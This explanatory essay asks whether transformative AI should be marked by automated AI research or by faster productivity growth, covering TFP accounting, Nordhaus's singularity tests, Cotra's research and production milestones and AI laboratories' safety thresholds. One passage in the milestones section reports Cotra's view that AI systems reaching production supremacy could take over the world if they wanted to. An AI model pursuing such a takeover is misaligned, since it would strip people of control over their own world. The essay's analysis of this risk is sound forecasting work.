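# What should mark the arrival of transformative AI: automated AI research or faster productivity growth?

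## What is the dispute, and what do the two measures measure?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy or society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasters, AI companies and economists use this term or a similar one, but they disagree about what evidence would show that such AI has arrived. Some watch AI research, looking at how much of the work of building AI systems has passed from people to AI and how much faster the systems improve as a result. Others wait for a sustained rise in economy-wide productivity growth, which is the rate of increase in what the economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment.

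In late 2026 the two measures gave different results. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI progress at Anthropic, one of the leading laboratories, was about twice as fast as before. US productivity growth, meanwhile, was close to normal. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in businesses outside farming rose 2.4 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 2.2 percent a year since 1947.

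A laboratory's pace of progress and a country's productivity growth are different quantities, and some of the people arguing over which should mark the arrival of transformative AI want them for different purposes. Forecasters will be inclined to use the laboratory's figure, and economists the national one.

### What counts as transformative

The term "transformative AI" goes back to Holden Karnofsky, who led the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy in 2016. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used it to mean AI that brings about a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. This is a much higher bar than the everyday word "transformative" suggests. Open Philanthropy later found that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because people already talked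 so much about a "4th industrial revolution". *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the example of widespread AI surveillance, which was already possible by then for a government with enough money and might permanently change how well authoritarian states can suppress dissent. The paper considers even this far short of an industrial revolution.

Karnofsky thought the rough definition left too much to judgement, so he added a more detailed one, which AI could meet in any of three ways. The first is to be able to do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition. The second is to be able to do the work that accounts for most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of its wages, for about what it costs to employ people. The third is to be a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons,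 that drives the transition directly. Karnofsky noted that AI able to do research unaided might still work alongside human scientists, and might get further that way. He also noted that neither definition strictly implies the other.

Karnofsky's two definitions already differ on the point later disputed. The rough one concerns what has happened to the world, while most of the detailed one concerns what AI systems can do. Economists have mostly followed the rough definition. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024), from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, distinguishes transformative AI, which concerns the scale and speed of change, from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which concerns how versatile the systems are. Karnofsky himself moved toward a definition based on capabilities. On the blog Cold Takes, he focused on AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science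 and technology.

In a 2020 report on when to expect transformative AI, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, defined it as software that could make the world economy grow about ten times faster. Growth had sped up by that much before, from roughly 0.1 percent a year before 1700 to roughly 1 percent a year after 1850. With the world economy growing at 2 to 3 percent a year, transformative AI would have to be capable of raising growth to 20 or 30 percent, provided that people used it everywhere it was profitable. At 20 percent a year, the world economy more than doubles in four years. Cotra called the standard very extreme, since most economists would not consider even 6 percent growth plausible in this century.

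Cotra's definition includes a growth rate, but it concerns how much AI *could* raise growth if people used it fully, whereas measured growth reflects what AI has already done. Suppose that software good enough to meet Cotra's standard exists next year, but regulators hold it back, its owner keeps it in-house, or most firms are slow to adopt it. If world growth therefore stays at 3 percent, transformative AI has still arrived under Cotra's definition. A run of years at 25 percent growth would be strong evidence that AI had already passed Cotra's threshold, but a run of years at 3 percent could mean either that nobody has built such software or that few people are using it.

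Even the run at 25 percent would leave some room for argument about its cause. Many things changed together during the Industrial Revolution, and historians still argue over which mattered most. If growth rose tenfold while software remained about the same share of the economy as today, it would be hard to say how much of the increase software had caused.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI", which he best-known describes as a "country of geniuses in a data center", and leaves growth out of the definition. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, spells this out as millions of systems that match or exceed the brightest people in almost every cognitive field, each working 10 to 100 times faster than any human. The three economists asked authors at a September 2025 conference to assume that this technology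 exists and work out what follows for their areas. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by the same economists, sets the bar at productivity growth of at least three to five times its historical average. The two approaches therefore don't divide neatly by profession, since the same people can use AI's abilities as a premise and its economic effects as a test.

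### How economists measure productivity

An economy can produce more because people work more hours, because they have more machines, software and buildings to work with, or because they get more out of the same hours and equipment. Growth accounting is the method economists use to separate these. It starts from things that statisticians can estimate, namely the growth of output after inflation, of the capital stock and of hours worked, and it treats whatever remains as growth in total factor productivity, or TFP:

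TFP growth = output growth − (capital share × capital growth) − (labour share × labour growth)

Each input's weight is its share of income. If workers receive 60 percent of what the economy earns, labour growth gets a weight of 0.6 and capital growth a weight of 0.4. Firms in competitive markets pay roughly as much for each unit of an input as one more unit would add to output, so an input's share of income approximates the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by 1 percent. Where markets are far from competitive, the weights are wrong, which makes the estimate of productivity growth wrong too.

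Suppose capital and labour each receive half of an economy's income. (This is close to the American split. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share at 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947.) In one year, output grows by 3 percent, capital by 3 percent and hours by 1 percent. Capital contributes half of 3, or 1.5 points, to output growth, and labour contributes half of 1, or 0.5. The remaining 1 point is TFP growth. Labour productivity, or output per hour, grows by about 3 minus 1, or 2 percent.

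The next year, companies invest heavily in data centres. Capital grows by 5 percent, while output and hours grow at the same rates as before. Capital now contributes 2.5 percentage points and labour 0.5, which together account for all 3 percent of output growth, so TFP growth is zero. Labour productivity, or output per hour, still grows by 2 percent, as it did the year before.

The difference comes from capital deepening, the economists' term for an increase in capital per hour worked. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, splits labour productivity growth into capital deepening, improvements in workforce quality (such as more education or experience) and TFP. Capital deepening equals capital's share times the gap between capital growth and hours growth. In the example, it contributes half the gap between 3 and 1, or 1 point, in the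 ordinary year, and half the gap between 5 and 1, or 2 points, in the data-centre year. The example leaves out improvements in workforce quality, which would reduce the residual further.

Something a little like the data-centre year may have happened in the United States. Sytsma compares 2010–2019 with the period from 2023 to mid-2025 and finds that capital deepening's contribution to growth in output per hour rose from about 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year, and workforce quality's from about 0.2 to 0.4. TFP growth improved only modestly. The comparison is descriptive, as Sytsma says, and cannot show that AI caused any of these changes. Still, it helps explain why economists interested in AI are reluctant to rely heavily on output per hour. A country can raise that figure for a while by buying many chips, whether or not anyone finds a better way of doing things with them.

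Nobody observes TFP directly. It is a residual, so it includes the effects of new inventions and better management, along with every error in the other terms. For example, if factories run their machines for longer in a boom, output rises but the measured capital stock does not, and the residual grows. Sytsma uses a series that corrects for this. The residual also covers the whole economy, so even many firms can become far more efficient without much effect on the national figure, unless their methods spread or they take business from less efficient rivals.

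### What AI research consists of

The other measure also needs to be broken into parts, because "AI is automating AI research" can mean several things. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into stages. Researchers come up with ideas and decide which to pursue. They design experiments, which involves writing and debugging code and assembling data. They then run the experiments, spreading large ones over many machines and watching for signs of failure. Finally, they analyse the results, which suggest new ideas. The experiments need chips as well as people, and a laboratory never has enough chips to test all its staff's ideas.

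The automation of AI research can range from a researcher asking a chatbot for hypotheses to teams of AI agents carrying out every stage. Chan and colleagues note that most existing tests of AI's research ability concentrate on software engineering and barely measure the ability to choose what to work on. They also expect the human part of the job to change as AI does more, for instance towards checking that the AI has designed and run its experiments correctly. A figure such as "AI now does 80 percent of the work" is therefore hard to interpret, because the work itself is changing.

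Automating a task is also different from speeding up a researcher. Suppose a researcher spends two-thirds of the week on code and the rest on thinking, reading and meetings. If AI makes the coding instant, each project takes a third of the time it used to. Further improvements in coding can't speed up the work any more, because the remaining tasks are the bottleneck. In practice, researchers will rearrange their week and use more code because it takes so little time. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, warned against reading this as eight times as much research. Assuming that the code was as good and as concise as before, Kwa's models gave a speed-up of more than two from coding agents alone. Others at METR dispute this conclusion.

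Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to get as much done as they do with it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares a tenfold uplift to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside the building. Hiring ten times as many researchers would achieve less, because people in large teams get in each other's way.

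Cotra argues that speeding up researchers is also different from speeding up progress, and that the gap can be large. A common measure of AI capability is effective compute, the processing power used to train a model multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Because the two are multiplied, their growth rates add. If each supplied half of past progress and training compute keeps growing at the same rate, then doubling the rate of total progress requires algorithms to contribute three times as much as before (one and a half times the old total, up from half of it). If algorithms had supplied two-thirds of past progress, they would need to contribute two and a half times as much.

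But better algorithms come from experiments as well as from people. Cotra assumes, for simplicity, that researchers' labour and the chips for experiments matter equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of each. With no extra chips, tripling the rate then takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the earlier steps, Cotra arrives at an uplift of four to nine. Faster laboratories also use up the easier ideas sooner, and each new gain takes more work than the last, so Cotra guesses an uplift of around ten for late 2026.

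These figures depend on the square-root assumption. If labour counted for two-thirds and chips for one-third, tripling the rate of discovery would take an uplift of about five. Different assumptions would change the figures but not the order of the quantities. In the same month, a laboratory might truthfully report that AI writes nearly all of its code, that its researchers work several times faster and that its models improve twice as fast. Only the last is the acceleration factor that METR estimated, which is the current pace of capability progress divided by an earlier one.

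Progress can also speed up for reasons other than automation, such as a company buying more chips or hiring better people. An acceleration factor alone therefore does not show that AI is responsible, much as a high growth rate alone would not show that software was. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration they saw. Acceleration does not require complete automation either. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the chance that research would speed up substantially well before AI could do all of it.

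### Defining, warning and triggering

Recessions are a helpful comparison because different markers of them serve different purposes. In the United States, a committee of economists decides when a recession began, usually months afterwards, when the data have settled. Investors who want early warning of a recession look at the yield curve, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, which has given both correct warnings and false alarms. The government extends unemployment benefits in a state without waiting for the committee, once the state's unemployment rate passes a level that the law fixes in advance.

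Much of the argument about transformative AI fails to separate these purposes. Someone who wants to define the event needs a measure that reflects why the event matters, and can wait for the answer. Productivity growth of several times the historical average meets that standard well. If such growth came and lasted, few people would deny that the economy had changed greatly.

Someone who wants a warning needs it early and should accept some false alarms in exchange. Chan and colleagues treat tests of AI's research abilities as leading indicators of whether research could be automated. A warning can also be correct while the danger is still some way off. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the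 company's early warning threshold. These findings are consistent because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk is high.

A trigger is a measurement that commits somebody to act. The people concerned must be able to check it, and it should be hard for them to argue their way around it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety commitments, contains an example. According to Cotra's summary, the company meets its threshold when it observes or expects capability progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause of the speed-up. The words "or expects" make sense in a trigger because a company may need to prepare before the acceleration is clear. They would be odd in a definition, because expecting an event doesn't mean it has happened.

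Productivity figures would make an awkward trigger, partly because statisticians revise them. In *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics gave its first estimate of growth for the year to the third quarter of 2026. The revised estimate was 2.4 percent. If the threshold for action had been 2.25 percent, the revised estimate would have met it but the first would not. A threshold of three to five times the normal rate would be much less sensitive to a revision of that size, but anyone using it would have to wait for the growth to happen.

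An economist might say that transformative AI has not arrived, because TFP growth has not tripled, while a forecaster says that governments should already be preparing, because AI progress has doubled at a leading laboratory. The two may not disagree, unless the economist adds that preparation can wait until TFP growth rises or the forecaster adds that the doubling is itself the transformation.

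## Why do economists propose productivity growth as the threshold?

Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal set their threshold at total factor productivity growth of at least three to five times the historical average. Wladawsky-Berger quotes them on how AI might produce such growth. It might bring radically new goods, services or production processes. It might change which inputs are scarce, above all by making cognitive labour abundant. Or it might lead to new kinds of economic organisations and institutions.

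This definition depends on productivity growth, whereas Cotra's depends on what AI can do. If every firm and hospital in a country reorganised around a fairly ordinary chatbot, and TFP growth quadrupled as a result, the chatbot would count as transformative AI. A far more capable system would not count if its owner kept it in-house.

In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the 2024 white paper that preceded the agenda, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal listed TFP as one of many indicators, alongside energy use, wages, interest rates and inequality. They added that no one point on any of these need mark a sharp boundary. Some of that caution remains in the later definition, which gives a range of "three to five times" the average rate of TFP growth rather than a single number.

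### The threshold in numbers

In the United States, TFP grew by about 0.8 percent a year on average between 1988 and 2022. Three to five times that rate is 2.4 to 4 percent, but output would grow faster than TFP. When firms get more out of each machine, they tend to buy more machines, so in the long run capital grows about as fast as output. If capital and labour each receive half of income and hours worked stay the same, output growth equals TFP growth plus half of output growth, so output grows twice as fast as TFP.

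| | TFP growth per year | TFP after ten years | Output growth per year | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent US average | 0.8% | +8% | 1.6% | +17% |
| Three times the average | 2.4% | +27% | 4.8% | +60% |
| Five times the average | 4% | +48% | 8% | +116% |

At the top of the range, output more than doubles in a decade. Explosive growth is much faster, with output growing about sixfold in ten years at 20 percent a year and nearly fourteenfold at 30 percent.

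However, the threshold is well above what earlier technologies achieved. *Understanding AI and Productivity*, a 2026 paper by the University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson for the Economic Innovation Group, discusses general purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, which are used in almost every kind of production. The booms they drove raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two. On the assumptions in the table, AI would have to add 3.2 to 6.4 points to growth in output per hour. Computers would not have met this threshold, and presumably the three economists intended that, because one low enough for the internet boom to meet would not single out changes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

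The threshold depends on which years the historical average covers. US output per hour grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s and by nearly 3 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, and Syverson notes that TFP followed the same pattern. The same multiple therefore gives a much higher threshold when the average comes from the boom years than when it comes from the 2010s. In Italy, TFP has barely grown since the 1990s, so five times the average is still close to zero, which is too low to be a useful threshold.

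A multiple also doesn't specify how long the growth must last. One good year can't be enough. US productivity jumped and then fell back during the Covid pandemic, and Syverson attributes this mostly to changes in who was working and how intensively firms used their equipment. If AI-driven growth has to last as long as the earlier booms did, economists couldn't confirm that transformative AI had arrived until a decade or so after the growth began.

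### Why use a figure for the whole economy?

Economists care about productivity growth because incomes per person cannot keep rising for long without it. Syverson compares it to a speed limit on living standards. A national threshold is also hard to reach through spectacular growth in only a few industries. Syverson calculates an industry's contribution to national productivity growth by multiplying its productivity growth by its share of all hours worked. If AI added 10 percentage points a year to productivity growth in an industry that accounts for 3 percent of hours, the direct contribution to the national figure would be 0.3 points. To approach the threshold, AI would have to change industries that employ many people, such as retail and health care, or create new ones that grow large.

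The best argument for defining transformative AI by productivity growth seems to be the comparison with the Industrial Revolution, which was important because it eventually changed how nearly everyone worked and lived, something a faster software industry would not do by itself.

Productivity growth is also measured by an agency that doesn't sell AI, the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes its figures on a schedule. Outsiders can measure the pace of research inside a laboratory only if the laboratory lets them in. A company can also inflate its own indicators unintentionally, as when AI agents write a lot of code and nobody knows how much of it was needed. No single laboratory can change national TFP much. AI companies can raise GDP by building data centres, and by 2025 their spending was large enough to stand out in national investment figures, but growth accounting subtracts the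 contribution of this added capital when calculating TFP.

Another advantage of TFP is that it measures results. A model that passes a law exam could make legal work cheaper, but TFP rises only when clients get more legal work from the same lawyers and computers. The drawback is that TFP can lag, because firms may take years to reorganise around a new technology, and statisticians can miss part of the gain.

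TFP also captures only some of the results that matter. The 2024 white paper treats social welfare, including health, happiness and a sense of meaning, as the final aim. TFP growth is at best an indirect guide to these, and it doesn't measure who receives the extra income. A growth threshold would also leave out some of the outcomes that people worried about AI most want to avoid. Autonomous weapons or AI surveillance could bring about a change as large as the Industrial Revolution, which would satisfy Karnofsky's definition, while TFP stagnated or fell.

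Proponents of the productivity threshold don't offer it as a reason to wait. With the economist Tom Cunningham, they organised *We Must Act Now* (2026), a statement that sixteen Nobel laureates joined. It calls for urgent preparation for an economic transformation that could be larger than the Industrial Revolution and much faster.

### Other thresholds

Tom Davidson, in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, examined whether AI could make the world economy grow by 30 percent a year or more. The 2024 white paper lists this rate, about ten times the average of the industrial age, among the proposed markers of transformative AI. At 30 percent, output doubles roughly every two years and eight months. Nobody could mistake such growth for an ordinary boom, but the threshold excludes changes most people would call transformative. An economy that grew by 12 percent a year for a decade would more than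 triple in size without coming close to the threshold.

Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann looks for world economic growth above about 10 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent now, according to *Economic Turing Test*, an unsigned summary of his position. Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella called 10 percent growth the real benchmark in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and was dismissive of companies that declare for themselves that they have reached AGI. After ten years of 10 percent growth, the world economy would be 2.6 times its present size, compared with 1.3 times at 3 percent.

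Mann's 10 percent figure is for the world, which makes it a far stricter test than the same figure for one country. China's economy grew by close to 10 percent a year for about three decades, largely by building factories and infrastructure, moving people out of farming and adopting technology that already existed elsewhere. The world as a whole can't catch up with a more advanced economy in this way.

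Mann's main test is about jobs rather than growth. AI passes for a job if an employer takes on an agent for one or three months, learns only afterwards that it was a machine, and finds that its work held up as a person's would have. Transformative AI has arrived once AI can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by pay, so that a surgeon who earns five times as much as a cashier counts five times as much. This comes close to Karnofsky's wage-based criterion. The weighting favours office work, where AI has advanced fastest, so AI could pass while most of the world's workers still had jobs that no machine could do.

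Despite its name, the economic Turing test measures ability, and critics in *Economic Turing Test* object that AI could pass it before many firms had adopted AI. Mann replies that the exact threshold matters less than whether AI is causing very large changes in the economy and society. That is a fair point about thresholds in general, but it doesn't answer the objection. Mann's growth figure is more useful than the test for judging whether the economy has already changed.

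Counting jobs is also difficult because the jobs change. The 2024 white paper raises this problem for definitions based on the share of human tasks that AI can perform. Machines have probably taken over more than 80 percent of the tasks that people did in 1800, and people went on to do other things. Anyone using Mann's test would have to decide whether AI must pass for half of today's jobs or half of the jobs that exist when the test is run. TFP avoids this problem because it requires no list of jobs.

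### Nordhaus's economic singularity

William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, asked what the approach to runaway growth would look like in economic data. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017), a draft of the paper he published in 2021, describes a singularity as a boundary that information technology and AI might cross, after which improvements would cascade through the economy and growth would keep accelerating. For Nordhaus, the crucial question was how easily information technology can replace other inputs.

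Economists express this as an elasticity of substitution. Suppose computing becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to labour. If the elasticity is 1.25, firms respond by using about 12.5 percent more computing per worker, so computing's share of their spending rises. With any elasticity above 1, computing and other information capital can come to dominate the economy. If the elasticity is 0.75, firms use only about 7.5 percent more computing per worker, and its share of spending falls. Cheap computing then matters less and less to growth, because firms still need workers, who remain scarce.

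Nordhaus simulated an economy of this kind. According to *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias about the 2015 version of his paper, he assumed that labour is constant, that technology makes capital 10 percent more productive each year, and that the elasticity between labour and information capital is 1.25. Growth accelerates in the simulation even though the rate of innovation never changes.

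Growth accounting helps to explain this result. An input that grows by 15 percent a year adds 1.5 percentage points to output growth if it receives a tenth of income, and 7.5 points if it receives half. So as information capital's share of income rises, the same rate of innovation produces faster growth. People also save some of the additional output and invest it in more capital.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* lists the six signs that Nordhaus proposed:

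- Capital is a good substitute for labour, with an elasticity above 1.
- Productivity growth is rising.
- Capital receives a rising share of income.
- The capital stock is growing faster than output, perhaps at an accelerating rate.
- The share of information capital is rising.
- A growing amount of productivity growth escapes the standard economic accounts.

Nordhaus checked the signs against the data and concluded that the singularity was not near. In the 2015 version, four of the six signs pointed away from a singularity. Productivity growth, for example, was slowing rather than speeding up. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about the paper, takes "not near" to mean not before 2100.

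The tests are good evidence that the economy was not on an accelerating path when Nordhaus collected his data, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the century. In his simulation, capital's share of income rises slowly, so economists would have plenty of warning. But if AI became able to replace most office workers within a few years, capital would suddenly be a much better substitute for labour than before, and estimates from earlier decades would be of little help.

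Some of the signs are also hard to use. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab built its Transformation Tracker partly on Nordhaus's list but left out three of its signs. The lab's researchers found it hard to keep estimates of substitutability up to date and to find regular figures for productivity growth that the official accounts miss. They were also unsure which way the ratio of capital to output should move. It might rise at first, if capital built up before automation had raised output much, and fall later, if each unit of capital produced increasingly more.

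### TFP or GDP?

One reason to prefer total factor productivity (TFP) to GDP is that GDP grows when the population grows, people work longer hours or companies build data centres. Building data centres also raises output per hour. Syverson calls TFP a more direct measure of what an economy can produce, and RAND, a research organisation, describes it as the measure economists generally regard as the best proxy for technology.

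But subtracting capital's contribution is a problem if AI transforms the economy mainly by adding capital. Suppose AI systems and robots do all the work, including making more AI systems and robots, so capital receives 100 percent of income. If the capital stock and output both grow by 25 percent in a year, TFP growth is 25 minus 25, or zero. At that rate, the economy would be about nine times as large after a decade without meeting the TFP threshold. In a less extreme case, capital receives 80 percent of income and grows by 20 percent, hours stay flat and output grows by 17 percent. Capital then accounts for 16 points of growth, which leaves 1 point for TFP growth, barely above the recent American average.

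Economists take this kind of growth seriously. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers AI that performs every economically valuable task better than people can. Output could then grow about as fast as firms accumulate computing power, which the paper estimates at 20 to 30 percent a year, because firms can add chips much faster than a population can grow. Energy supplies, cooling and the limits of chip-making could slow them, however. Agrawal and colleagues describe a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which labour's share of income approaches zero even though people keep some economic role. Growth accounting would then give nearly all the weight to capital.

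In practice, TFP would probably grow. Firms replace workers with machines when doing so lowers their costs, and producing the same output at lower cost would appear as TFP growth during the changeover. AI may also make discoveries, which raise TFP in a way that building more of the same machines does not. In their survey of growth models, Trammell and Korinek distinguish AI that lets capital "self-replicate" from AI that lets it "self-improve" by producing knowledge, and conclude that sufficiently advanced AI would probably do both. Still, TFP could miss much of the change, and Korinek, who helped to write both the survey and the TFP definition, has since used a wider set of measures. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) tracks GDP, wages, unemployment and labour's share of income to 2030. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage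 point to GDP growth by then.

The better measure therefore depends on how fast the economy is growing. When a country's GDP grows by 5 or 8 percent, a construction boom or a growing workforce may be responsible, and TFP helps to rule these out. If the whole world's GDP grew by 20 percent a year for several years, neither would be a plausible explanation, and subtracting capital's contribution would mostly hide the change. A sensible threshold would be either TFP growth of three to five times its average or sustained world GDP growth of at least 10 percent a year. An economy of self-replicating machines would meet the second condition even if its TFP growth were zero.

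## Why do AI forecasters and laboratories propose the automation of AI research?

Economic growth can confirm that transformative AI has arrived only after the economy has changed. Forecasters and AI companies watch for the automation of AI research instead, mainly because they expect the change to be dangerous or very fast and want to know beforehand.

Their argument starts from what AI research produces. A system that automates radiology makes radiology cheaper. A system that automates AI research makes better AI arrive sooner, including the systems that will later read X-rays, run factories or design weapons. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company gives this as a reason for testing its models on AI research before energy, robotics or weapons development. Faster AI research alone could make all the other threats it worries about develop very quickly. (Anthropic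 adds that AI research is easier to assess than other fields and probably suits what its models are already good at.)

The effect could also arrive within months. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes one form of self-improving AI in which a new generation of models appears about every four weeks, five times as fast as in 2024. Three generations would then fit into one quarter, the shortest period for which the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes productivity growth.

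Preparation is slower. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic doubted that one security measure, isolated networks, would be feasible in the next one to two years, and noted that powerful AI may arrive in that time. Leading AI companies say they will redirect resources to making AI safe and secure once it can do their research. But when Wiblin introduced an interview with Cotra recorded in October 2025, he pointed out that none of them had said what fraction of their AI labour they would redirect. Competition might make it very hard to spare any. The plan also requires the companies to notice when AI has become able to do their research.

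The case for using automated AI research as the marker depends on faster research leading to much better AI. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that some observers see AI's growing role in research at the leading companies as evidence that full automation is coming. They may be right, but automated research could still run short of chips or good ideas after a brief spurt, and the warning would then have been a false alarm. Supporters of this marker accept that risk. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has made a similar case against relying on GDP.

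This is a good argument for treating automated AI research as a warning that transformative AI is coming, but a weaker one for defining transformative AI that way. If AI took over all the work at the laboratories and the resulting models were only slightly better, nobody would compare the change with the Industrial Revolution. Karnofsky's detailed definition comes closest to counting automated AI research as transformative, but it still requires the technology produced by that research to transform the world.

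### Cotra's six milestones

Forecasters who use the automation of AI research as their marker can still mean very different things by "automated". Cotra argues that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. Looser terms such as "AGI" cause even more confusion. In January 2026, Cotra described a dispute over whether AGI already existed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Dean Ball had claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 basically was AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Cotra and many others concerned about existential risk disagreed.

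In predictions published earlier in 2026, Cotra defined "full automation of AI R&D" with a thought experiment. If the leading AI company dismissed all its technical staff and its progress on the relevant benchmarks slowed by less than 25 percent, AI would have fully automated its research. Cotra admits that the 25 percent is arbitrary, and in a later post on Planned Obsolescence she identifies three less arbitrary points on the same scale.

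No major industry has ever been able to produce anything without people. Farmers have far more machinery than they did in the year 1000, but if nobody could do any farm work, the combine harvesters would stand idle and people would starve. AI reaches what Cotra calls adequacy in a field when it can make at least some progress without people, however slowly and clumsily. It reaches parity when removing the AI would slow the field more than removing the people, and supremacy when removing the people would speed the field up. AI has already reached supremacy in chess, where a person paired with a chess program can hold a draw against another program by accepting every move the partner suggests, but contributes nothing.

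The two losses need not add up to 100 percent, because people and machines make each other more productive. Suppose a laboratory would lose 95 percent of its pace without its AI and 80 percent without its staff. The laboratory has passed parity, but its staff still make it five times as fast as the AI would be alone. It also fails the 25 percent test by a wide margin, although Cotra describes that test as somewhat beyond parity.

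Cotra thought that AI research had not yet reached adequacy when she wrote the post. If AI agents replaced every researcher and engineer, she expected them to get stuck and progress to stop within weeks, but she was not sure, because tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might advance the field a little over several years. Nobody is likely to know when adequacy is reached, because no company would hand its research to AI that could barely do it. The other milestones are almost as hard to observe. A laboratory could send its staff home for a few months and measure what happened, but one racing its rivals probably won't.

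Someone who waits for adequacy could also miss a large acceleration, because a laboratory could have the tenfold labour uplift that Cotra guesses and still be unable to continue its research without people.

Cotra applies the same three milestones to AI production, which covers everything AI systems need to exist and run, including chips, the factories that make them, the makers of the factories' equipment, and power plants. At adequacy, machines could just about keep all of this running without people. At parity, losing the AI and robots would harm production more than losing the human workers. At supremacy, human workers would only get in the way.

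Cotra expects the research milestones to come first. Counting from 2026, she thinks AI research will reach adequacy within a couple of years (about 2028), parity a couple of years after that (about 2030) and supremacy within another year (about 2031). The last step is the shortest because parity would give the field the equivalent of millions of researchers, compared with thousands today. In November 2026, she wrote that METR's findings about Anthropic, taken at face value, pointed to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected.

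The systems produced by this process would probably learn new skills from far less data than today's models need. Cotra thinks they could therefore learn to operate robots, mine ore and manufacture semiconductors. Reaching adequacy, parity and supremacy in AI production would then mostly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control. Once AI reached supremacy, people could contribute nothing useful to any physical task with a clearly measurable result, from generating power to launching a spacecraft. Every country would depend on an automated military, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to.

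This is the most speculative part of the scheme. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, argues that AI might never be able to sustain itself without people. He and Cotra disagree partly because they differ on how good humanoid robots are and how much manufacturing relies on tacit knowledge, which workers have but have never written down. If Lee is right, AI could pass every research milestone and still depend on human workers. An economist would then have good reason to doubt that those milestones marked the transformation.

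### The laboratories' thresholds

AI companies need thresholds that they can apply without dismissing their staff. In 2023, METR proposed that these companies publish policies for managing severe risks, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve that have done so. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (whose current policy is the *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026) have each included thresholds for automated AI research. Each company asks both whether AI could replace its researchers and whether progress has become much faster.

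| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | A "superhuman research-scientist agent" | Models can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |
| Speed | Twice the baseline, observed or expected | Five times the baseline, for several months | "Substantially" faster than the baseline |
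| Baseline for speed | Both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate without much help from AI | The pace in 2024 | "Historical rates" |

A company whose models improved three times as fast as in 2024, thanks to AI, would probably cross Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds for speed but fall well short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical threshold. Anthropic can also act on a forecast, while OpenAI calls its speed test a lagging indicator and treats the superhuman research agent as the leading one. A model reaches OpenAI's earlier threshold, High, if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024.

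Anthropic gives an example of what doubling the rate of progress would mean. Suppose that in a normal year the company trains with three times as much computing power as the year before, and its algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows ninefold. Doubling that rate means making two years' progress in one, so effective compute would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. The baseline must come from at least three generations of models, so that one slow or lucky release doesn't determine the result.

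In July 2026, Anthropic also decided that its threshold would not be met if AI contributed a great deal but progress did not speed up. For example, AI tools might keep growth in effective compute at ninefold when a chip shortage would otherwise have cut it to threefold. The company wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI progress keeps accelerating because AI does more of the research. If other factors keep cancelling AI's contribution, progress may continue at the same rate.

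This makes sense for a company worried about runaway progress, but it is an odd measure of automation, because AI could do most of the research without the company crossing the speed threshold. The replacement test would be met only once AI could substitute for the entire research staff. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has been hard to apply, and it had already clarified the wording in April.

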